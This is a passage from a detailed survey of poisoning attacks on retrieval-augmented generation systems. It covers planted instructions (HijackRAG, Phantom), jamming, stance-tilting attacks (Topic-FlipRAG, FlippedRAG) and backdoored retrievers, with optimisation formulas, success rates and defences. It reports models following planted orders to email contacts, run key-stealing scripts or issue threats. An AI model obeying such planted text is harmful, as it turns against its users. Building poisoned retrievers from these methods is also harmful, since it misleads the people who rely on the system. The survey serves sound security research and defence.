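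The gap between 23% and 91% may overstate the effect of the hijack wording itself. The full attack puts five different hijack texts in the prompt, and one that works may be enough. Without the hijack texts, the five black-box passages for a question are identical. Testing five copies of one hijack text would have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of having five tries. Song and colleagues did find a similar pattern with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 MS-MARCO questions, where a bare order succeeded on 34% and one with hijack wording on 65%.

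Zhang and colleagues give Contriever as the default retriever, but the 91% matches their result for Contriever-ms, a version trained further on MS-MARCO. With plain Contriever, the black-box attack succeeded on 85% of the Natural Questions set.

The white-box attack did worse even though it retrieved at least as well. The black-box F1 was already 0.99, so better retrieval could add almost nothing, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the swaps made the passages less natural and therefore less effective on the model. The size of the drop varied. On Natural Questions, it was only from 96% to 95% with LLaMA 2, and from 95% to 93% with LLaMA 3 and a third retriever, ANCE. PoisonedRAG's white-box version had the same weakness on one question set, so there is fairly good reason to think that tuning a passage purely for the retriever can make it worse at changing the answer.

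### Other retrievers, reworded questions and more passages

Passages prepared for one retriever often worked with another. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate was 85 to 95% when the retrievers matched and 63 to 94% when they differed. Between Contriever and ANCE, it was 63% in one direction and 86% in the other.

This was an easy test, though. The figures for matching retrievers are those of the black-box version, whose passages open with the user's question. In that version, only the choice of hijack texts depended on the retriever. Passages made by swapping individual tokens may transfer far less well, as Zhong and colleagues' passages did.

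Zhang and colleagues also tested two defences. Paraphrasing the question before retrieval lowered the attack's success rate by 3 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and question set, to between 79 and 90%. Paraphrasing had been about as ineffective against PoisonedRAG.

The other defence was to retrieve ten passages instead of five. The F1 score fell to about 0.67, which looks like a large drop in retrieval but is simple arithmetic. Five planted passages can fill at most half of ten places, so even if the system retrieves all of them, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1:

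$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}\approx0.67$$

The measured F1 scores were 0.66 and 0.67, so nearly every planted passage still reached the model. With fifty places, the highest possible F1 would be 0.18.

The extra genuine text lowered the success rate from 90–97% to 69–88%, but Zhang and colleagues report that the rate stayed relatively stable as they raised $k$ further, up to 50. By contrast, PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA had fallen by more than half at $k=50$. Although the two experiments used different models, this difference is what you would expect if genuine passages can contradict a false fact but not an order.

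Genuine passages can still protect a system by ranking higher than the planted ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that white-box injected instructions succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. When they added more texts containing the correct answers to the corpus, success fell to 14% with a medium-sized addition and 10% with a large one. The F1 score for retrieving planted passages fell from 0.93 to 0.26 with the medium addition, so the attack failed mainly because most planted passages no longer reached the model.

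### Getting an order retrieved without knowing the question

HijackRAG assumes the attacker knows the user's question, at least roughly, because the retrieval text is made from it. Xu and colleagues therefore class it as an attack on fixed, known questions rather than on whatever people may later ask about a topic. In the original tests, the system retrieved none of the planted passages for 300 questions the attacker hadn't chosen.

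Planted instructions work poorly without such text to get them retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted instructions in 11 standard text collections and found that ordinary questions never retrieved them. Adding instructions to a document that already ranks well can also push it out of the results. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, added override instructions to product listings that had ranked tenth in a search system. Only 50.5% of the edited listings stayed in the top ten with keyword search, and 68.0% with embedding search, because the added text diluted the content that had matched the query. When Yin and colleagues skipped retrieval and gave the same listings directly to the reranker, these instructions were the strongest of the seven attacks they tested.

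Chang and colleagues got around the problem by searching for a prefix of about ten tokens that brings the passage's embedding close to the question's. The search requires query access to the embedding model but not its parameters. With the prefix, the planted text nearly always reached the top five. But a prefix made for one embedding model may fail on another. One made with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. The attacker also still has to choose a question to target, so HijackRAG's assumption remains even with a better prefix.

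### What a harmless phrase can't measure

A fixed phrase is easy to score and, unlike a false answer, very unlikely to appear by accident. But the attack aimed only to make the phrase appear in the response, so a model that answered the question properly and then added the phrase would presumably count as hijacked. A user would also notice the phrase at once, and the result doesn't show whether the same model would follow an instruction to do harm.

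Chang and colleagues' experiments with email assistants show how much the instruction itself matters. They took a collection of real corporate emails, added one malicious email for each of ten questions, and gave the assistants tools to search mail, send mail and run code. The ranges below cover three ways of getting the malicious email retrieved.

| Order in the planted email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
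|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 2–16% | 0–4% |
| Email all of the user's contacts | 92–99% | 58–84% |
| Run a script that steals access keys, single agent | 2–4% | 18–26% |
| The same, in a team of agents | 56–80% | 36–56% |

GPT-4o almost always sent the emails, though a test with only a fixed answer would have made it look fairly resistant. Chang and colleagues think the model is cautious about openly suspicious text such as a script but willing to finish what looks like routine office work. In the team, the agent that runs code may receive the script from another agent without seeing the email it came from, which would explain why GPT-4o's caution largely disappeared there. Each task had only ten questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 16% and 92% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

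The same researchers also tested 11 small open models in ordinary RAG systems, where a single planted instruction made them answer "Yes" to unrelated questions. The attack's success rate was often close to 100%. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than their base versions.

### Do newer models still obey?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is uneven but suggests that some models have become more resistant. When Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG, they also tried planting one injected instruction per question. This succeeded on 67 to 85% of Natural Questions queries across four GPT models, and on 78 to 95% of HotpotQA queries. GPT-4o was the most resistant on both sets and GPT-4o-mini the least. The system retrieved the planted text for about 90% of the Natural Questions queries, so GPT-4o followed the instruction roughly three-quarters of the time when the text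 was retrieved.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the HijackRAG attack in *InceptionRAG*, with two planted texts among ten retrieved passages. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's false answer. Each cell gives the results for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

| Model | HijackRAG | Ordinary injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
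| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65%, 73%, 64% | 70%, 70%, 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42%, 49%, 41% | 55%, 80%, 38% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning version | 38%, 54%, 31% | 37%, 82%, 39% |

HijackRAG worked less often on the two newer models than on GPT-3.5-Turbo for every question set, but on HotpotQA the newer models followed the ordinary instruction more often. HijackRAG's wording comes from a 2023 competition, and developers have had plenty of time to train models against similar prompts, so its decline probably reflects that wording more than a general resistance to planted instructions. These figures also can't be compared directly with the original success rates of 90% or more, which came from tests where all five passages were planted.

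Reasoning before answering seems to help more against planted instructions than against false facts. Song and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. HijackRAG's success rate fell from 65% to 32%, although 95% of its passages were retrieved in both cases. The success rate of PoisonedRAG, which plants false facts, fell only from 58% to 51%. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues gave a similar result for InstructRAG, a defence that has the model explain which passages support its answer. With GPT-4o-mini, InstructRAG cut the success rate of black-box injected instructions from 94% to 41%, but that of black-box PoisonedRAG only from 62% to 57%. A false fact can survive a check for supporting passages because, unlike an instruction, it supports an answer.

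That explanation doesn't hold for every model. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, planting one instruction per question. The attack succeeded on 49% of questions from Natural Questions, 56% from HotpotQA and 48% from MS-MARCO. With InstructRAG as a defence, the rates were 46%, 58% and 32%, a clear improvement only on MS-MARCO. Perhaps a small model asked to explain its answer just justifies the answer it would have given anyway.

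A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it resists attack either. Song and colleagues found that the larger of their reasoning models were harder to attack, while Chang and colleagues found that larger models were no safer and sometimes less safe. The developer's training may matter more. In a benchmark of ten models by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude was markedly more resistant than the rest.

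The largest recent test supports this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as agents. An attempt succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and robustness depended more on the model family and training method than on general capability. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on 44 to 81% of the other models they were tried on.

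These rates are far below HijackRAG's, but they measure something different. The participants had an easier task in two respects, since they didn't have to get their text retrieved and could see the whole conversation. But they had to make the model harm the user and hide it, which is much harder than making it print a phrase, and the rates count the failed attempts that led up to each successful attack. No model in the competition resisted every attempt. An attacker who can plant text repeatedly needs only one success. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one in 200 would succeed about 63% of the time.

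## Phantom and Topic-FlipRAG: planted text that affects many questions

PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG build the planted passage around a question that the attacker has to know in advance. Few attackers can predict how a stranger will word a question, but many could predict that it will name a certain brand or concern a certain controversy. Phantom plants a document that the system retrieves for any question containing a chosen word. Topic-FlipRAG edits documents so that they rank well for many questions on a topic and shift the answers towards one side.

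### Phantom: tying a document to a word

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, assume an attacker who gets one document into a victim's files, for instance by email. The attacker picks a trigger that people will type for their own reasons, such as "iPhone" or "LeBron James". The planted passage joins three strings:

$$p^*=s_{\text{ret}}\oplus s_{\text{gen}}\oplus s_{\text{cmd}}$$

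The command is $s_{\text{cmd}}$, while $s_{\text{gen}}$ makes the model more likely to follow it and $s_{\text{ret}}$ gets the passage retrieved. HijackRAG's passages have much the same parts, but Phantom's $s_{\text{ret}}$ has to match all questions that contain the trigger and no others.

Simply repeating the trigger many times fails. Passages made that way never reached the top five, because the retriever compares the meaning of whole texts. Chaudhari and colleagues instead took $n$ ordinary questions $q_j$, made a copy of each with the trigger $t$ added, and searched for the $s_{\text{ret}}$ that minimises

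$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q_j),f_p(p')\big)-\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q_j\oplus t),f_p(p')\big)\Big]$$

where $p'=s_{\text{ret}}\oplus s_{\text{cmd}}$. When Sim is the inner product, this simplifies to

$$L=-\,f_p(p')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[f_q(q_j\oplus t)-f_q(q_j)\big]$$

The sum is the average change that the trigger makes to a question's embedding. The search therefore points the passage's embedding in that direction, and the rest of the question matters much less. The search swaps tokens using the retriever's gradients, as HijackRAG's white-box version does.

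The second stage uses the language model's gradients to choose $s_{\text{gen}}$ so that the response is more likely to begin with the words the attacker wants. Some models followed the command without this stage.

### What Phantom made the models do

For each trigger, the researchers used 25 real MS-MARCO questions that contained it and repeated the test three times. The system retrieved five passages with Contriever and missed the planted one for at most 10.7% of questions. The ranges below cover three triggers per behaviour.

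| Model | Refusals without attack | Refusals with attack | Hostile opinions with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51–52% | 87–93% | 80–91% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13–33% | 88–100% | 81–89% |
| Gemma 7B | 49–57% | 67–85% | 83–84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7–19% | 75–93% | 85–96% |

The Gemma models refused about half the questions even without an attack, so their refusal rates under attack overstate its effect. With "Spotify" as the trigger, Gemma 7B's refusals rose only from 57% to 67%, while Vicuna's rose from 16% to 100%.

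Hostile opinions never appeared without the attack, but they were crude. The command told the model to begin by saying that it hated the brand or person. Llama 3, which has the highest figures, often did so and then answered the question normally. Such a response is very different from a slanted answer that a user might believe.

The optimised string $s_{\text{gen}}$ mattered most for eliciting behaviour that safety training discourages. It raised Vicuna's hostile answers about LeBron James from 17% to 81%. With the string, Vicuna insulted the user in 52% of cases and Llama 3 produced death threats in 28%, both up from 0% without it. The string made less difference in getting Llama 3 to call an email tool that the user hadn't asked for, which worked 55% of the time without it and 64% with it.

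Chaudhari and colleagues couldn't compute gradients for OpenAI's models, so they left the string out and tested only refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51 to 68% of the questions and GPT-4 refused 11 to 25%. They don't report how often either model refused without the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of these refusals.

They also tried the attack on ChatRTX, Nvidia's program for answering questions about the files on a user's computer. One planted file made ChatRTX open its answers about Xbox with a hostile declaration. Another, planted among roughly 50,000 corporate emails, made it print the retrieved emails when a question contained "credit". These were demonstrations with no measured success rate.

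### Which words work as triggers

A word can work as a trigger only if it changes the question's embedding enough. A simplified version of this condition is that some vector $v$ and threshold $\tau$ satisfy $f_q(q)\cdot v>\tau$ for questions with the word and $f_q(q)\cdot v<\tau$ for questions without it. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words from MS-MARCO questions, and only about half worked more than once.

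The passage's success also depends heavily on the retriever. A passage tuned for Contriever ranked in the top five only 16% of the time with a further-trained version of Contriever, and never with two other retrievers. But a passage tuned on MS-MARCO was retrieved every time in Natural Questions, so knowing the retriever apparently matters far more to an attacker than knowing the documents. The attack's success on ChatRTX is a little surprising because its retriever was undisclosed, though its collections were small, so the passage had fewer others to compete with.

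BadRAG, a related attack, uses a group of words as the trigger. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Republican", for which BadRAG also collects terms such as "red states" and "pro-life". It then tunes passages to match questions that contain any of these terms and not to match other questions. *MIRAGE* (2025) objects that such attacks require someone to insert the trigger into the user's question, which is rarely feasible. This is a good objection to triggers made of meaningless tokens, but users who ask about Xbox type the trigger themselves.

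### Jamming: making the system refuse

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, study only attacks that make a model refuse to answer, which they call *jamming*. A business might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Refusals attract little suspicion because models often decline to answer, and a refusal contains no false claim to check.

The attacker plants one "blocker" document per question. It consists of the question followed by fifty tokens that start out as exclamation marks. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there, and asks the system the question with each version in the corpus. The version whose response most resembles a refusal goes into the next round. The attack needs no access to the parameters of the retriever or the model, but it takes an average of 160 rounds, or about 5,000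 queries, per blocker, and the system has to index each edited version before the attacker can test it.

Shafran and colleagues counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack, which avoids the problem with Phantom's refusal figures. Blockers jammed 28 to 73% of these questions across six open models, two retrievers and two question sets. Llama 2 7B was among the most vulnerable, at 58 to 72%, and Mistral 7B was the least vulnerable, at 28 to 45%. The researchers suspect that training a model to refuse unsafe requests makes it easier to jam, but they compared too few models to be sure.

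A blocker has little effect beyond its target question. The system never retrieved one for any other test question. When the target question was reworded, the system still usually retrieved the blocker, but refused to answer only 2 to 16% of the time. Blockers made for the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers are also gibberish, with an average perplexity of 291 against 16 for genuine documents, so a simple filter catches most of them.

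Phantom's refusals show that a command tied to a trigger can affect many more questions. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) spreads refusals differently, by planting text that activates the model's safety training. When the attacker had access to the retriever's parameters, 785 planted texts were enough to target 4,232 HotpotQA questions, more than five per text.

### Topic-FlipRAG: tilting a whole topic

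*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets questions without a single correct answer. The attacker chooses a topic, such as whether people should become vegetarian, and a document that already argues for the desired side. The attacker then tries to get that document retrieved for as many questions on the topic as possible.

First, a language model reads a list of likely questions, extracts the main points they raise, and finds which ones the document neglects. It then adds those points by changing words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. The edits may change at most about a fifth of the text and must keep its meaning close to the original. The model is also told to preserve the document's stance, because without that instruction the edits drifted towards neutrality.

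Second, the attacker adds a string $T$ of ten tokens to the edited document $d'$. The search for $T$ uses the gradients of a public ranking model, whose relevance score is $R$, and averages over the whole set of questions $Q$:

$$\max_T\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}R\big(q,\,d'\oplus T\big)$$

The attacker doesn't need the target retriever's parameters, but the attack succeeds less often without them. The target documents rose in the rankings 75 to 79% of the time on the public model and 42 to 52% of the time on three other retrievers.

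Gong and colleagues tested this on PROCON, a collection of arguments for and against more than 80 controversial proposals. GPT-4o wrote up to 40 questions per topic. For each topic and side, the researchers altered the five least relevant documents on that side. The system retrieved three documents per question. Leaving out either of the attack's two stages removed about two-thirds or more of the extra shift in Llama 3.1's answers.

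None of this requires false statements. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) points out that automated fact-checkers have no correct answer to enforce on such questions. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) considers manipulation that relies only on selecting true material.

### Measuring a shift in stance

To measure the effect, Gong and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, score each response as 0 (opposing), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supporting). If $s_i$ is the score before the attack and $s'_i$ the score after it, the *average stance variation* (ASV) is

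$$\text{ASV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert s'_i-s_i\rvert$$

For Qwen2.5, ASV was 0.49 whether the attacker wanted support for the proposal or opposition to it. For Llama 3.1, it was 0.48 when the attacker wanted support and 0.50 when the attacker wanted opposition.

The ASV of 0.49 is an average distance on a scale from 0 to 2, not a success rate of 49%. Nearly half the answers could have moved one step, from neutral to supporting, or about a quarter could have moved two steps, from opposing to supporting. An attack success rate counts how many answers end up where the attacker wants them. ASV measures only how far answers move, so an answer that was already there adds nothing, and one that moves the wrong way still raises it.

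Answers on these topics also vary from one run to the next, so ASV was about 0.24 even without an attack, roughly half the headline figure. Gong and colleagues subtract this baseline and report a net effect of 0.24 to 0.26, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for PoisonedRAG's method adapted to the same task.

FlippedRAG, from an overlapping team, shows how differently the two kinds of measure can behave. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, get the target system to repeat its retrieved documents, and use them to train an imitation of its retriever. They then tune short strings on the imitation and add them to documents on the desired side. They also report an "average stance variation", but theirs keeps the direction:

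$$\text{signed ASV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\,(s'_i-s_i)$$

where $d$ is $1$ if the attacker wants support and $-1$ if the attacker wants opposition. Random movements now largely cancel, and without an attack the value was between −0.03 and 0.07. So even the two papers' ASV figures can't be set side by side. These are FlippedRAG's results for 30 topics with Llama 3, when the attacker wanted support:

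| Attack | Success rate | Signed ASV |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 27% | 0.03 |
| PoisonedRAG | 57% | 0.76 |
| FlippedRAG | 63% | 0.70 |

The injected instruction succeeded on about a quarter of the topics, but the average barely moved, so other answers must have shifted almost as far in the opposite direction. FlippedRAG and PoisonedRAG each did better on one measure, but their success rates differed by only two topics out of 30, and PoisonedRAG did better on both measures when the attacker wanted opposition.

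*Confundo* (2026) uses another measure, sentiment, to compare its own attack with Topic-FlipRAG and FlippedRAG on PROCON. Sentiment is different from stance, since an answer can support a ban in thoroughly negative language.

RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, protected less well against FlippedRAG than against false facts. It cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 40% for support and from 53% to 47% for opposition. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many loaded terms in a one-sided passage, enough of which survive the keyword filter. The attacker also altered three to ten documents per topic while the system read only three, so the planted ones may often have outnumbered the rest.

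### Do the tilted answers change people's minds?

Gong and colleagues had 54 students use either a clean or a poisoned system and then rate their views from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). Support for becoming vegetarian averaged 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the group whose system favoured it. Support for colonising space was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the group whose system opposed it. Chen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between groups on three other topics.

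With groups this small, some of the difference could have existed beforehand. *DiscourseFlip* (2026) tracked how opinions changed and found that 52% of people who used a manipulated system moved in the attacker's direction, while opinions in the clean group stayed largely stable. The effect on readers therefore looks real, at least in the short term.

### Why a few test questions can miss the attack

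An operator who doesn't know the trigger has to hope that a test question contains it. If one question in a thousand does, the chance that 200 randomly chosen test questions all lack it is

$$0.999^{200}\approx0.82$$

The operator would need to test about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Phantom's retrieval string is tuned to keep the document out of the results for questions without the trigger, so tests with those questions would look normal.

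With a topic-wide attack, the operator may well ask an affected question and learn nothing from it, because the answer reads normally, may contain no false statement, and could have leaned that way by chance. If we assume, for simplicity, that every change of stance is one step and that answers vary independently, Gong and colleagues' figures imply that about 24% of answers change between two clean runs and 49% change under attack. If the operator repeats five questions, two or more answers will change about 35% of the time without an attack, and at most one will change about 20% of the time during an attack. With forty questions, the operator would expect about ten changes without an attack and twenty with one, which is much easier to tell apart. Recording the direction of each change would help further.

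Few published defences address attacks of this kind. Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 attack papers and classed 31 of them, including some on data extraction, as aiming at an overall effect across unknown future questions or records. Only two of the 56 defence papers and one of the 15 evaluation papers they reviewed deal with such attacks.

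## Backdoored retrievers: changing which documents are found

PoisonedRAG, HijackRAG and Topic-FlipRAG leave the retriever unchanged and tailor the planted text to it. An attacker who can alter the retriever can make it return text that it would normally rank far down. A backdoored retriever has the trigger in its weights, whereas Phantom, by Chaudhari and colleagues, builds the trigger into a planted document.

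### How training binds a trigger to a passage

A retriever learns from matched questions and passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering (2020)* describes the usual method, contrastive training. Each example has a question $q$, a passage $p^+$ that answers it and several passages $p^-_j$ that don't. With $s$ as the retriever's score, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P^+,\qquad P^+=\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{s(q,p^-_j)}}$$

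If the right passage scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, $P^+$ is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the right passage's score to 4, $P^+$ rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. Collecting wrong passages takes almost no extra work, because in a batch of $B$ question-passage pairs, each question can use the passages from the other $B-1$ pairs.

Nothing in this formula checks that $p^+$ really answers $q$. An attacker can therefore add pairs in which many different questions contain the trigger and all have the planted passage as their "right" one. Since the questions share little else, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to move any question with the trigger towards that passage. Ordinary pairs keep the rest of the retriever's behaviour in place. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, write the combined objective as

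$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. A small share of poisoned pairs can be enough, and the slope of the loss suggests why:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(q,p^+)}=-(1-P^+)$$

Training pulls a question and its paired passage together most strongly when they match badly. A planted passage unrelated to the question starts with $P^+$ near zero, so the pull is close to its maximum.

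### Tying a topic or a phrase to planted text

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, assume that a developer fine-tunes a retriever on the attacker's dataset and that the attacker gets one document containing an instruction into the corpus. Poisoned pairs in the dataset link that document to questions about a topic, either Alzheimer's disease or nutrition. Fine-tuning updates only the question encoder, so the document's embedding stays fixed while the embeddings of questions on the topic move towards it.

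The backdoored retriever ranked the planted document first for 97 to 100% of questions on the topic. When Clop and Teglia instead planted passages written to match the topic, without changing the retriever, one of these passages ranked first for 17 to 63% of the Alzheimer's questions and 6 to 14% of the nutrition questions. Nutrition questions share no single keyword, which makes them hard to match with planted text alone, and the backdoor helped the attacker most on these questions.

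A developer running ordinary tests would have thought the poisoned fine-tuning had succeeded. On a medical collection, the top result was relevant for 48% of ordinary questions before fine-tuning, 52% after clean fine-tuning and 51% or 52% after poisoned fine-tuning.

In *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains the retriever, publishes it and supplies poisoned texts for the corpus. The trigger can be a rare string that the attacker types or an everyday phrase, such as "Can you tell me", that users type without knowing its effect. Each kind of question has its own false answer. For example, a triggered "who" question retrieves texts naming Jordan. On the four question-answering datasets, poisoned questions made up only 2 to 6% of the training questions.

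Users can also set off a backdoor by mistake, as in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), which uses grammatical errors as the trigger. Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, in *Your RAG is Unfair*, use a backdoor to produce social bias instead of false facts.

### Models often reject false context when told to check it

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DisarmRAG*, criticise older attacks for assuming an unrealistically trusting model. Deployed systems often tell the model to check what it reads, and many models can then spot a falsehood. The researchers ran five older attacks on Natural Questions against five models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o-mini, and varied the instructions. These are averages of their full results:

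| Instruction added to the prompt | All five attacks | Three strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 74% | 82% |
| None | 56% | 61% |
| Check the context and use real-world knowledge | 23% | 26% |

Dai and colleagues summarise the checking prompt's effect as a fall in attack success from 82.3% to 22.3%. That exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the 82.3% matches the average for the three strongest attacks under the short-answer prompt, which helps the attacker. Compared with no added instruction, the checking prompt still cut attack success by more than half. GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable model. With the checking prompt, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded against it 44% of the time, compared with 17 to 27% for the other four models.

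This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that a warning about errors in the document made three strong models far less likely to repeat a false sentence. So the success rates above 90% in the original papers probably overstate how often the attacks would work on a well-configured system answering questions about public facts.

Attack success rates may be a better guide for private or recent information than for well-known facts. A model can reject a document that names the wrong composer because it learned the right name in training, but its training won't have included a company's deadline for expense claims. The rates also don't count the true reports of recent changes that a model would wrongly reject if it checked documents against what it had learned.

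### What a corrupted retriever can add

An attacker wants the model to receive text that weakens this checking. Such text is unrelated to the user's question, so, as with HijackRAG's instructions, an unaltered retriever won't normally return it by itself. One method tunes tokens to force the text into the results, but this produced a perplexity of 2,818, against 35 for normal text. Dai and colleagues instead edit the retriever so that a chosen question brings up the unrelated text along with false passages about the question itself.

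They keep the edit small by restricting how the retriever's weight matrices can change:

$$W'=W+UV^{\top}$$

$U$ and $V$ have very few columns. If each has one column, 2,000 numbers determine the whole change to a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, instead of a million. The editing method also penalises any movement in the embeddings of the chosen question and its neighbours. Without that penalty, ordinary retrieval on Natural Questions largely stopped working.

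With the checking prompt in place, PoisonedRAG and GASLITE, which also tunes planted text for retrieval, succeeded 16 to 59% of the time across six models and three question sets. With the edited retriever, the rate was 69 to 95%, but Dai and colleagues edited the retriever separately for each question. When they edited one retriever for 25 questions at once, success with GPT-4o-mini was 78 to 83%.

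| | Clop and Teglia | Cheng and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Developer fine-tunes on the attacker's data; one planted document | Developer uses the attacker's retriever; planted texts | Developer uses the attacker's retriever; planted texts |
| What activates the attack | A topic | A rare string or an everyday phrase | A chosen question |
| Models behind the success rates | Three, of 7–8 billion parameters | Four, of about 7 billion parameters | Six, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1 |
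| Attack success | 91–100% with two models, 17–92% with Vicuna | 61–90% on four question sets | 69–95%, with models told to check the context |
| Effect on ordinary retrieval | Almost identical to clean fine-tuning | In a later test, recall rose 2 points on the training set and fell 7 on two others | Recall fell by about 1 point or less for one question, 3–4 points for 25 |

In their later test of TrojanRAG, Dai and colleagues also ran it against GPT-4o-mini with the checking prompt. Even when the backdoor retrieved only false passages, the attack succeeded just 41 or 42% of the time. PoisonedRAG succeeded 39 to 48% of the time with an unaltered retriever. A backdoor therefore adds nothing if the attacker's passages would rank at the top anyway. It helps when the attacker can't predict how people will word their questions, or wants to deliver text that doesn't match the question.

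### Doing damage without planting anything

These three attacks need planted text as well as a corrupted retriever, but Xu, Hua and Xiao's attack doesn't change the corpus. They study agents that search in several rounds, where the system adds the user's original question to each new query. A trigger in that question therefore reaches the retriever in every round, even though the attacker can't control the agent's queries.

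One of their retrievers returns irrelevant passages when the question contains the word "author". With this retriever, the agent answered 42.5% of ordinary HotpotQA questions correctly, about the same as with the original, but only 18.3% when the researchers inserted "author" into the questions. On 90 questions that already contained "author", replacing the original retriever with the backdoored one cut correct answers from 43% to 12%.

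Another version promotes a document already in the corpus. The researchers chose an article about Pavia Cathedral, which then appeared in the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. They also trained a retriever to keep the agent searching. At its strongest setting, searches took 78 to 88% more rounds and 80 to 126% more time on average.

An attacker who can't add text to the corpus can't freely choose a false answer, but the corpus may already contain a document that is useful to promote, such as an expired travel policy in a company's files.

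### How a corrupted retriever could reach a developer

Developers routinely download retrievers, and many use versions that strangers have modified. Dai and colleagues counted over 355 fine-tuned variants and 67 compressed ones of a single embedding model, BGE-M3, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A Korean variant had more than 85,000 downloads and a Spanish legal one more than 75,000. An attacker could plausibly publish a variant for some language or profession that the original serves poorly.

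These download figures show an opportunity for attackers, but they don't show that anyone has used it, and a downloaded model may never be deployed. The technical barrier seems low, since *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems (2026)* applies weight editing to BGE-M3 itself and to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation (2025)* assumes that a poisoned retriever enters coding assistants by the same route and then fetches vulnerable code.

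For most of these attacks, the harder part is getting text into the same developer's corpus, because someone who publishes a retriever usually doesn't know who will install it or what documents they hold. This matters less if the corpus includes public web pages, or if the attacker only wants to degrade answers. Outsourced fine-tuning gives an attacker a more direct route, because a contractor who prepares both the training pairs and the document collection has everything Clop and Teglia's attack requires.

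### Checking a retriever

A checksum confirms that a file is the one its publisher released, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. If the developer stays with one version, the checksum also prevents a later swap, which matters because an attacker could keep uploading versions aimed at new questions. Safe file formats such as safetensors stop a model file from running hidden code, but they don't protect against malicious weights.

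Ordinary benchmarks detect a backdoor only if it lowers the retriever's scores. TrojanRAG's seven-point losses appeared on question sets other than the one used for training, so it is worth testing on unrelated material. Comparing the retrieved passages with those from the original retriever can reveal more. The agent's trivia searches never returned the Pavia Cathedral article with the original retriever, but after the attack about 2 to 3% of them did, even without the trigger. An unrelated article appearing that often is reason to investigate, but only someone who reads the passages as well as the scores would notice it.

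Inspecting the weights looks less promising. Dai and colleagues assumed a defender who knows which layers changed and has the clean original, and who could therefore use that instead. Even then, the summary statistics they compared were nearly identical for the clean and backdoored models.

Xu, Hua and Xiao tested seven backdoor detectors. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random triggered question as more suspicious than a random clean one, and recorded how far this was from the 50% expected from guessing. On the "author" type of backdoor, five detectors were 38 to 47 points from 50%. After a short round of extra training by the attacker, they were only 15 to 29 points away. Even these distances overstate how useful the detectors are, because a detector that consistently rates triggered questions as less suspicious is also far from 50%, and a defender wouldn't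 know to reverse its ratings.

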